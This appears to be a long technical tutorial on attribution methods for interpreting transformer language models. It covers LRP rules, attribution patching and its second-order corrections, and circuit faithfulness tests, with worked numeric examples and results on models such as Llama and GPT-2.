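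At a nonlinearity with one input, the identity rule passes all the relevance on to that input. Llama's MLPs use SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z). For SiLU, the rule amounts to holding the sigmoid constant at its current value. The result differs most clearly from gradient times input near z = −1.28, where SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28. The slope there is 0, so gradient times input gives 0. Holding the sigmoid constant at 0.22 gives 0.22 × −1.28 = −0.28, the neuron's actual value.

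Transformers needed more rules. According to *A Close Look*, early implementations left out the MLP blocks. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalization as the main reasons for unreliable explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalization divisor as constants.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules that also send relevance through the attention weights. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, modified ordinary gradients in three places and named the result GIM. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used LRP's coefficients instead of gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching. The three methods agree on normalization but not on softmax:

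| Operation | AttnLRP | GIM | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Divisor constant | Divisor constant | Divisor constant |
| Softmax in attention | Gradient at the actual scores | Gradient at a higher temperature | Attention weights constant |
| SiLU or GELU in the MLP | Identity rule | Ordinary gradient | Identity rule |
| Products of two activations | Halved | Halved | Halved in gated MLPs |

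### Normalization

A normalization layer divides a vector by a measure of its own size. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so dividing by length makes the first output 3/5 = 0.6. (Real layers use a slightly different measure of size, but the argument is the same.) For this output, gradient times input gives 0.384 to the first entry and −0.384 to the second. These must sum to 0 because scaling the whole vector up or down leaves the output unchanged. If we hold the divisor at 5, the first entry gets 0.6 and the second gets 0.

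Edin and colleagues give another reason for freezing the divisor. Ablating a component usually shortens the vector, so normalization scales up everything that remains and partly hides the loss. Freezing the divisor removes this compensation, so the score measures what the component contributed before the rescaling, which isn't quite what an ablation of the real model measures.

### Softmax

An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each available position to get attention scores, which a softmax turns into weights. The head then adds up vectors called values in proportion to these weights.

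RelP holds the attention weights constant, so relevance flows only through the values. Suppose a neuron at "in" affects the answer only by helping a head attend to the landmark. Ablating the neuron could stop the model from answering "Rome", but RelP would give it a score of zero.

AttnLRP uses the gradient at the actual attention scores. If x_i is a score, s_i its weight and R_i the relevance that reaches the weight, the score gets

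x_i × (R_i − s_i × Σ R_j)

Softmax turns scores of 2 and 0 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0. The other 0.76 goes to a bias term and doesn't reach the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues defend this term because softmax gives equal, nonzero weights even when all the scores are zero. But the rule doesn't remove saturation, since with scores of 10 and 0, only about 0.0005 of the relevance reaches the scores.

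GIM addresses a related problem that Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0, and the first two carry the same useful value while the third carries nothing. Suppressing one of the useful positions shifts its weight to the other, so the output hardly changes. Suppressing both changes it a lot. If g_k is the gradient of the target with respect to weight k, the gradient for score j is

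s_j × Σ s_k × (g_j − g_k)

The two useful positions have equal g, so they cancel, leaving only the third position's tiny weight. With g equal to 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for the first score is 0.495 × 0.009 = 0.0045. GIM recomputes the softmax at temperature 2 during the backward pass, which flattens the weights and raises this product to about 0.03.

Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they checked, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. However, GIM's correction assumes that an upstream change always affects all the interacting scores together, which they call a naive assumption. The correction suits questions about removing information from several places at once better than questions about a single attention score.

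### Products and the half rule

A transformer multiplies activations in three places: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two branches of a gated MLP. Edin and colleagues show how gradient times input can overcount such products, using an input X = 3 that feeds both a query, 4 × 3 = 12, and a key, 5 × 3 = 15. The product of the query and key is 180, but gradient times input gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360, because it credits X with the whole product once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient corrects the result to 180.

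RelP applies the same correction to gated MLPs. A neuron's activation is h = SiLU(W_gate x) × (W_up x). Arora and colleagues, who developed RelP concurrently, show why it needs the half rule:

1. Write SiLU(W_gate x) as s × (W_gate x), where s is the sigmoid factor, and freeze s.
2. What remains, h = s × (W_gate x) × (W_up x), is a product of two linear functions of x.
3. By the product rule, gradient times input has two terms, one for each branch. Each equals h, so the total is 2h.
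4. Divide the gradient by 2, and the total is h.

For example, with x = 1, a gate weight of 2 and an up weight of 3, the sigmoid of 2 is 0.88, so h = 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. With the sigmoid frozen, h is 5.28x², its gradient at 1 is 10.57, and half of that is 5.28. The ordinary gradient, which also includes the change in the sigmoid, is 11.83.

Without the half rule, relevance would double each time it passed through a gated MLP. A path through three gated MLPs would count eight times as much as it should, which could change the ranking of units as well as the total.

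With a zero baseline, the half rule gives completeness without an integral, apart from any relevance that bias terms absorb. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), the halved gradients are 1.5 and 1, so the scores are 3 and 3, the same as those of integrated gradients. The guarantee doesn't extend to other baselines. With a baseline of (1, 0), the scores are 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 and 3 × 1 = 3, a total of 4.5, although the output rises by 6. The scores may therefore not sum to the change in output when a study uses a contrasting prompt as the baseline.

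Halving is also a crude way to divide credit among separate components. Edin and colleagues call the correction an oversimplification because a component's output may affect one factor much more than the other.

None of these changes affects the forward pass. In PyTorch, a user marks the frozen quantities as constants.

### The case for the rules

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2 7B by removing tokens, once with the most relevant first and once with the least relevant first, and measuring the gap between the two curves. When the model predicted the next word of Wikipedia text, the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for gradient times input. They attribute the poor results of gradient methods to noise, since gradients in deep networks can change erratically from one input to the next.

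The same backward pass scores every hidden neuron, and LXT, the method's software library, returns these scores. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, Achtibat and colleagues looked for neurons behind the answer "Arctic" to "The ice bear lives in the". One high-scoring neuron in layer 17 responds to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron related to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This shows that the two neurons can jointly steer the output, though strong amplification is a much bigger change than removing a neuron's normal contribution.

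Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The other prompt in each pair swaps the names. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with the effects measured by patching, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. RelP also did better in the other seven models, but the gains for attention outputs were smaller. The MLP result is for a layer's whole output at each position, so it doesn't establish the same accuracy for single neurons. Arora and colleagues applied RelP to neurons and found better circuits with one backward pass than integrated gradients found with ten.

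GIM's best-known result is on the MIB benchmark, where it averaged 2.13 on one measure, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. That measure averages the share of the target that circuits of different sizes preserve, so a score above 1 means that the circuits typically produce a larger logit difference than the full model. On MIB's other measure, which penalises any departure from the full model, GIM and EAP-IG were about equal. GIM seems good at separating units that support the target from units that oppose it, but this doesn't make its circuits more like the full model.

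### The case against them

The scores these rules give depend on how a network arranges its calculations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. If the network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, splitting the score equally between the two factors at each multiplication gives the inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), they get 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input 8 in both cases, and removing any one input lowers the output by 24.

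They then trained two small image classifiers with the same weights and a simplified form of attention that allows either order of multiplication. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary attention has a softmax between its multiplications, which prevents this reordering. The problem is less serious when comparing neurons within one model than when comparing models with different designs.

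Researchers also choose the rules by hand, and the best choice varies. You et al. compared attributions in BERT with the effects of removing single tokens. On short movie reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, which doesn't propagate relevance through the softmax, and 0.22 for AttnLRP, which does. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal. In Llama 2, by contrast, AttnLRP did clearly better, although the models and tests differ. Integrated gradients did worse than both in BERT, with correlations near zero, so implementation invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

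Edin and colleagues' own tests show similar variation. Unfreezing the normalization divisor cut GIM's score on one deletion test from 0.69 to 0.36 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised the equivalent score on five of six datasets but usually worsened results on a companion test. Changing the softmax temperature, GIM's most original feature, generally mattered less than the other two modifications.

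*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces the manual work by applying LRP rules to the graph of basic operations that PyTorch records. Users don't have to rebuild each architecture, but someone still has to choose a rule for each operation. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing rules overlook the transformer's encoding of token positions and therefore violate conservation.

A more basic objection is that the frozen model behaves differently from the original. Its attention weights don't change when a query changes, and its normalization doesn't adjust when a component is removed. Scores can therefore add up exactly in the frozen model and still be wrong about the original. Arora and colleagues use the frozen model only to choose neurons, then test those neurons in the original model. This is the right way to use these methods, and it works for any of them.

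### Layer-wise target propagation

The earlier formula for a neuron's direct effect on the "Rome" logit compares the neuron's output direction w_u with the unembedding vector for "Rome", so it leaves out the neuron's effect through later layers. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a method that includes this effect by carrying the target, here the unembedding vector, back through those layers. At each depth, this produces an effective target t, the direction in the residual stream that would ultimately raise the logit. The neuron's score is its activation times the dot product of w_u with t.

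The backward calculation mirrors the two additions in a transformer layer:

t_mid = t_above + MLP_back(t_above)

t_below = t_mid + attention_back(t_mid)

MLP_back and attention_back are linear approximations that use activations saved during the forward pass. Each is a weighted sum of paths. By default, the gate and up branches of the MLP each get a weight of 0.5. In attention, the value path gets 0.5 and the query and key paths get 0.25 each.

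These defaults match what AttnLRP gets by halving at every product, and the softmax rule also comes from AttnLRP. Target propagation and AttnLRP should therefore give similar scores, but the main experiments include neither AttnLRP nor RelP as a baseline. Target propagation did well on deletion tests against other methods, including integrated gradients. It adds the ability to adjust the weights. Token scores were most accurate with 50 to 70 percent of the weight on the content paths (value and up), whereas scores for heads and neurons were best with about 20 percent. Jantsch and colleagues chose equal weights as a compromise.

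On long question-answering prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, the method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching. On 200 prompts of the kind used to test RelP, its scores for all 1,024 attention heads had a correlation of 0.80 with those from exact patching, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of the heads had almost no effect, so their order was close to arbitrary.

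The scores fall well short of completeness. The softmax rule loses about 2.3 percent of the relevance per layer, so over 32 layers the sum of the token scores differs from the logit by about 73 percent of the logit's size. The method also explains only logits, so it can miss components that help an answer by suppressing its competitors. It ignores interactions between components too, an error that second-order corrections try to estimate.

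## Attribution patching and its errors

Attribution patching estimates what an activation patch would do, using an ordinary gradient instead of modified backward rules. If a unit has activation a on one prompt and a′ on another, and M is the target, the estimated effect of changing a to a′ is

(a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a, with the gradient taken at a

When a unit's activation is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, attribution patching sums the products over all its entries.

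Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains the method with two prompts that differ in one word. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should continue with "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt and save every activation.
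2. Run it on the second prompt and save every activation.
3. Backpropagate from the target on the second prompt to get a gradient for every activation.
4. For each unit, subtract the second prompt's activation from the first's and multiply by the gradient.

Each score estimates how far the target would move toward "Mary" if the experimenter copied that one activation into the second run. Patching in the other direction works the same way, except that the experimenter takes the gradient on the first prompt.

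Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes about 30,000 times less compute.

The estimate assumes that the target changes linearly with the patch, which is more plausible for small changes. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that it worked well for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Nanda recommends the method for finding candidates to test, not for confirming them.

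### The error in a small example

Suppose the target is M(a) = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 2. The true change is 4 − 1 = 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching gives 2 × 1 = 2. The estimate is too low because the slope rises from 2 to 4 along the way.

A second-order correction accounts for the change in slope. It is half the second derivative times the square of the distance moved:

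½ × 2 × 1² = 1

Adding the correction to the estimate gives 3, which is exact because a² has no terms above second order. The size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate is 1/2 = 0.5. This ratio is the reliability score discussed below, and a higher value means a less reliable estimate.

The direction of the patch also affects the estimate. Moving from 2 to 1 changes the target by −3, but the gradient at 2 is 4, so the estimate is −4. The correction is again 1, and the reliability score is 0.25.

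### Two causes of false negatives

Kramár and colleagues found two causes of false negatives, which are important units that wrongly score near zero, and proposed a fix for each. They call the improved method AtP*.

Saturated attention is one cause of error in attribution patching. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and one has an attention score 6 higher than the other. The softmax gives the higher-scoring position a weight of 0.998. If a patch to its key reduces the difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.498. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient gives an estimated change of only −0.015.

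AtP* avoids the error from approximating the softmax linearly by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key. It then multiplies the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient of the target with respect to those weights. It still uses a linear approximation for everything after the softmax. Making this correction for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

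The other cause is cancellation. A neuron can raise the target directly while lowering it through a later layer. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so the true total is 0.5. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −5, an error of 11 percent, the estimated total is 0.

The remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then adds the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a ten-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives the neuron an estimate of 5, while the other nine passes give 0. The neuron's final score is 5/9, or about 0.56, instead of zero. The score is close to 0.5 only by coincidence.

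GradDrop needs an extra backward pass per layer, and averaging over many prompts reduces its benefit because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For many pairs, they recommend only the softmax fix for attention units and plain attribution patching for neurons.

They also propose checking for effects the ranking may have missed by patching random sets of units and comparing the results for sets that include a given unit with those for sets that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among the unverified units. The method relies on the effects of patching several units being roughly additive.

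### From units to connections

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Each component's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so a patch can change one term of that sum for one receiver only. For a connection from u to v, the score is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the two prompts. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections, and the same two forward passes and one backward pass score them all.

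In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) kept the connections with the largest absolute scores and compared them with circuits researchers had already identified. On two of three tasks, edge attribution patching (EAP) recovered these circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that uses actual patches.

EAP's individual scores were much less accurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27 percent of the variance in the measured effects. The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, which Syed and colleagues interpret as EAP overestimating effects by a factor of about two, but random scatter could also account for that slope. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which produces a slope of about 0.52 whenever the two sets of scores are equally spread out. The outliers they examined, where the target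 levelled off partway through the patch, are better evidence of overestimation.

EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues' version of EAP, can reduce such errors by averaging the gradient over several steps. If a moves from 1 to 2, the true change in a² is 3. EAP estimates it as 2, while EAP-IG with five steps averages the gradients at 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1 and estimates it as 2.8. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits built from actual patches were sometimes better than both.

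However, averaging doesn't always bring a score closer to the effect of a single patch, as the IG-inputs scores for h₁·h₂ showed. All components change together as the embeddings change, so the gradients reflect their interactions. EAP-IG is better suited to choosing a circuit than to predicting the effects of individual patches.

According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), EAP and both versions of EAP-IG (logit-difference and divergence) need a second prompt aligned with the first. This limits their use on ordinary text, which rarely comes with one.

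### Curvature in the rest of the network

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analysed where the error comes from. With δ = a′ − a, they write the effect of a patch as

true change = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target with respect to the unit's activation. The middle term is the second-order correction from the a² example, extended to vectors. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the patch.

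The Hessian includes curvature from every computation between the patched unit and the target. Suppose a unit passes a on unchanged and a later layer squares it. The unit has no curvature, but the target is a², so attribution patching is still off by 1. A correction based only on the unit's own curvature would miss the whole error.

Zhang and Wang found that this is typical. Across three model families, the network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750 percent, far larger than those of the uncorrected estimates.

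They conclude that earlier remedies such as AtP* and GIM are incomplete because they address only local effects. In one comparison on Pythia-410M, the error for attention heads was 4.4 percent with attribution patching, 2.9 percent with their reimplementation of AtP*, 2.6 percent with GIM and 1.0 percent with the network-level second-order correction.

The error for neurons depends on where the experimenter measures them. Before the activation function, the median error in Pythia-410M was 35.2 percent, and the correction lowered it to 11.7 percent. After the activation function, where researchers usually define a neuron's activation, the error was 4.3 percent, and the correction lowered it only to 4.0 percent. Plain attribution patching is often accurate enough for neurons defined this way.

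### Computing the correction

The full Hessian of a large activation would be far too big to compute, but the correction needs only its product with δ. Software can get this Hessian-vector product (HVP) with a second backward pass:

1. Compute the gradient g of the target, keeping the record of how it was computed.
2. Take the dot product g · δ, which is a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation, which gives Hδ.
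4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ and halve it.

For a², g is 2a and δ is 1, so g · δ = 2a. The derivative of 2a is 2, and half of 2 × 1 is 1, as before. On Pythia-410M, the corrected estimates took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

The reliability score uses the same quantities:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |gradient · δ|

The score is near 0 when the correction is small relative to the estimate, and near 1 when the correction is as large as the estimate and could cancel it.

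If the patch is large, the remainder can be larger than the correction. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and computes the gradient and correction at the start of each. For M(a) = a³, with a again moved from 1 to 2, the true change is 7. The gradient gives 3 and the correction adds 3, for a total of 6. With two steps, the estimate is 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75. Doubling the steps cuts the error from 1 to 0.25, consistent with the general bound on the remainder, which shrinks as 1/K².

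### Error rates by model

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on three tasks. The name task uses sentences like the one about John and Mary. The year task asks for a plausible end date after prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". The fact task asks for a factual completion. For each prompt, they took the five components with the largest measured effects and divided the average error of their scores by the range of all measured effects. These are some of the results, in percent:

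| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP | Five-step HVP | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| GPT-2 Small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
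| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The correction worked well on names, except in Pythia-410M, where a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps fixed this.

On facts, most of the error remained. This is puzzling, because IG along one head's own path should converge to the exact effect of patching that head. In Gemma-2-2B, two ways of following the path agreed to within 0.1 points, yet both were about 40 percent off. Unless the target changes abruptly over a very short stretch of the path, more steps probably wouldn't help, and something other than curvature may be causing the error.

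### Screen, flag, fix

Zhang and Wang propose screening all units with attribution patching, then applying the correction only to those whose reliability score exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.3.

In GPT-2 Small, for example, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated words and had the seventh-largest measured effect on the name task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, low enough to leave it out of most circuits. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed, so the correction mainly helped heads near the cutoff.

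The score flags most bad estimates but also many good ones. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The threshold also affects how much computation is saved. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97 percent of the full correction's benefit with 28 percent of its computation. In tests on three other models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7 to 19 percent of components and reduced the median error by only 10 to 30 percent.

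Another problem with the procedure is that computing the reliability score requires δᵀHδ, and half of that value is the correction. An experimenter who has flagged a unit can therefore already correct it. Flagging saves compute only if the fix is the multi-step version, which takes more compute, or if the score comes from an approximation that takes less.

### Cost compared with IG and exact patching

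Zhang and Wang measure compute in backward passes per head. Attribution patching takes one, the HVP correction two, its K-step version 2K, and IG one per step, so five-step HVP and ten-step IG both take ten. They compared these two on nine tasks. HVP was significantly better on two and tied with IG on the other seven.

They also report that on the name task in Pythia-410M, five-step HVP had an error of 18.0 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for 35-step IG, and used less than a third of the compute. But ten-step IG had an error of 17.3 percent there, so this is weak evidence that HVP is more efficient.

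The difference in compute is much larger for big models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten-step IG on each head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task. The single-step HVP correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. They attribute the difference to batching, since one HVP can cover all heads at once.

Batching changes what the correction measures, though. Suppose M = a·b and both units move from 1 to 2. Patching a alone raises M by 1, which the gradient estimates correctly. An HVP computed for both units together adds 0.5 to each score because it includes their interaction. The resulting scores of 1.5 sum to 3, the effect of patching both units, but each is higher than the effect of patching one unit alone.

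Without batching, patching a head exactly is simpler than correcting its estimate. An exact patch takes one forward pass, which is less compute than an HVP or IG needs for that head. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the run times of correction and exact patching on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 neurons with four-step HVP took about 132 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the patches ran in batches and the HVPs did not.

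Their newer method, Guided-AP, uses exact patches to correct the estimates. It patches 64 neurons chosen to represent the whole layer and adds the median error of their estimates to every estimate it doesn't check. This works because the errors on a given prompt often have the same sign. It also patches the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates. On the name task, the total error was 1.47 percent of the total measured effect with attribution patching, 1.31 percent with multi-step HVP and 0.95 percent with Guided-AP, which took under three seconds per layer.

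The 64 neurons have to be representative. Using the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the total error on two of three tasks, compared with no adjustment. Adjustments based on errors from earlier prompts don't always help either. They reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent on facts in two models, but increased it by 52 percent on names in Qwen2.5-7B.

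Exact patching is therefore the better fix for a short list of doubtful units. HVP corrections may still help when there are too many units to patch and the experimenter can accept scores that include interactions.

The evidence for HVP corrections comes mostly from pairs of short prompts that differ by one token or a swapped name, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the effect of patching one unit at a time, so it would still miss components that can compensate for one another.

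## Choosing the unit and testing the circuit

Ablating many components at once reveals compensation between them. The usual experiment ranks all the units by attribution, keeps the top k as the circuit, ablates the rest and measures how much of the behaviour remains. The circuit's size depends heavily on what counts as a unit, so the experimenter chooses the unit first.

### The available units

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, offers these units in each layer, at each token position:

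| Unit | Number per layer | What fixes the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Entry of the residual stream | 4,096 | Nothing in particular |
| Entry of the MLP's output | 4,096 | Nothing in particular |
| Attention head | 32 | The architecture |
| MLP activation (a neuron) | 14,336 | The nonlinearity |
| SAE feature, with a dictionary eight times the stream's width | 32,768 | A separately trained network |

Attention heads are few and clearly separate, but each one outputs a whole vector and may have several functions. The other units are single numbers, and they differ in whether their axes are interpretable.

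Arora and colleagues call a set of axes privileged if the architecture encourages meaningful quantities to line up with them. The element-wise nonlinearity makes the neuron axes privileged. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes 1.41 and 0. ReLU changes neither number, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The network's function therefore depends on the axes along which the nonlinearity acts.

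No such function acts on the individual entries of the MLP's output. A neuron with an activation of 2 and output weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) contributes (1, 1, −1, 1) to that output. Including this contribution in a circuit takes one unit if the units are neurons and four if they are output entries. In a real model, a single neuron's contribution can be spread over thousands of entries.

### Circuit faithfulness and circuit completeness

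The test compares four values of the target: m(all) for the intact model, m(none) with every unit ablated, m(C) with only the circuit C left intact, and m(not C) with only the circuit ablated. Two ratios summarise them:

circuit faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

circuit completeness = [m(not C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This completeness is unrelated to the completeness axiom. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.2 with everything except the circuit ablated, and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated. Then faithfulness is (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8 and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

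Three functions from earlier sections show why one ratio isn't enough. In each case, the circuit contains only the first unit, and ablation sets a unit to zero:

| Target | m(all) | m(C) | m(not C) | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(n₁ + n₂, 1) at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n₁·n₂ at (2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2A − B at (3, 1) | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

For min(n₁ + n₂, 1), the first unit is enough to produce the output but isn't necessary, because the second unit is a backup. Only the completeness score reveals the backup. For the product, the first unit is necessary but produces no output alone. In the miniature Colosseum network, faithfulness exceeds 1 because the circuit leaves out neuron B, which opposes the answer. A score above 1 therefore doesn't mean that the circuit matches the model more closely.

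The type of ablation also affects which units a circuit must include. Mean ablation sets each unit outside the circuit to its average value over the dataset, which preserves information that all the prompts share. A circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" therefore needn't include the units that make the model predict a verb.

### Neurons on subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used this test to compare units on a set of sentence fragments that Marks and colleagues built for their work on SAE features. The next word after each fragment should be a verb that agrees with its subject, and a second version of the fragment changes the subject from singular to plural or the reverse. In the simplest template, "The parents" should be followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". The other three templates add words before the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", followed by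 "does", and "The secretaries near the cars", followed by "have". The target is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form.

For each template, they averaged the attribution scores over 300 training pairs, kept the highest-scoring units, and used mean ablation to test the circuit on 40 new pairs. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection.

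With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs at similar quality. Much of the earlier work comparing neurons with SAE features used MLP outputs, which made neurons look far worse than they are. The difference in size may be because MLP activations had a wider spread of attribution scores and more outliers, so a few units could account for more of the effect. The highest-scoring activations were also distributed across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring outputs were concentrated in the last two.

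SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when units were ranked by integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by ranking with RelP instead, which gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons. RelP helped SAE features less. It slightly improved results for features trained on MLP outputs but not for those trained on the residual stream. Part of the apparent advantage of SAE features therefore came from the attribution method.

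Each of the 200 units is a neuron at one token position, so a neuron that matters at two positions counts twice. For a five-token prompt, the model has about 2.3 million such units, and the circuit contains less than 0.01 percent of them.

The advantage over MLP outputs also appeared in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In those models, neurons came close to SAE features, and widening the SAEs made little difference. The advantage also held when the scores used a baseline of zero instead of a second prompt, which ordinary text rarely has. But these results all concern one grammatical choice in short, regular sentences, and a less mechanical behaviour might need many more neurons.

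The neurons mostly made sense for the task. In "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons that scored highest at "secretaries" and "near" were largely in middle layers and responded to whether a noun was plural. At "cars", just before the verb, the highest scorers were in late layers and related to the form of the verb. Automatic descriptions of the neurons were less helpful. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, but its description mentions "words indicating qualities or categories".

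A circuit can also include the connections between neurons. To weight a connection, Arora and colleagues calculate how much of the receiver's attribution came through the sender:

flow = (sender's contribution to the receiver's activation / receiver's activation) × receiver's attribution

In the miniature network, "Colosseum" contributes 2 of neuron A's activation of 3, and A has an attribution of 6, so the flow from "Colosseum" to A is 2/3 × 6 = 4. In Llama, the analysis started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. Counting only direct effects, which leaves out paths through other neurons' MLPs, gave the best results. Even so, reaching a faithfulness of just over 80 percent took about 100,000 connections, which is too many to read through, unlike a list of 200 neurons.

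### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's researchers had studied how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin without writing down the middle step. The researchers' analysis used learned features. Arora and colleagues repeated it on 50 questions of this kind, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead.

They attributed the sum of the five highest next-token logits and kept each neuron whose score was at least 0.5 percent of that sum, apart from 12 they excluded by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those Anthropic's researchers found in a different model.

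To check each group's role, they multiplied its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups, all except the one for "state". For instance, suppressing the Texas group led the model to name the capital of another state.

They also varied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, across all 50 questions. This alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases, which is good evidence that the model performs the second step internally and that this neuron takes part in it.

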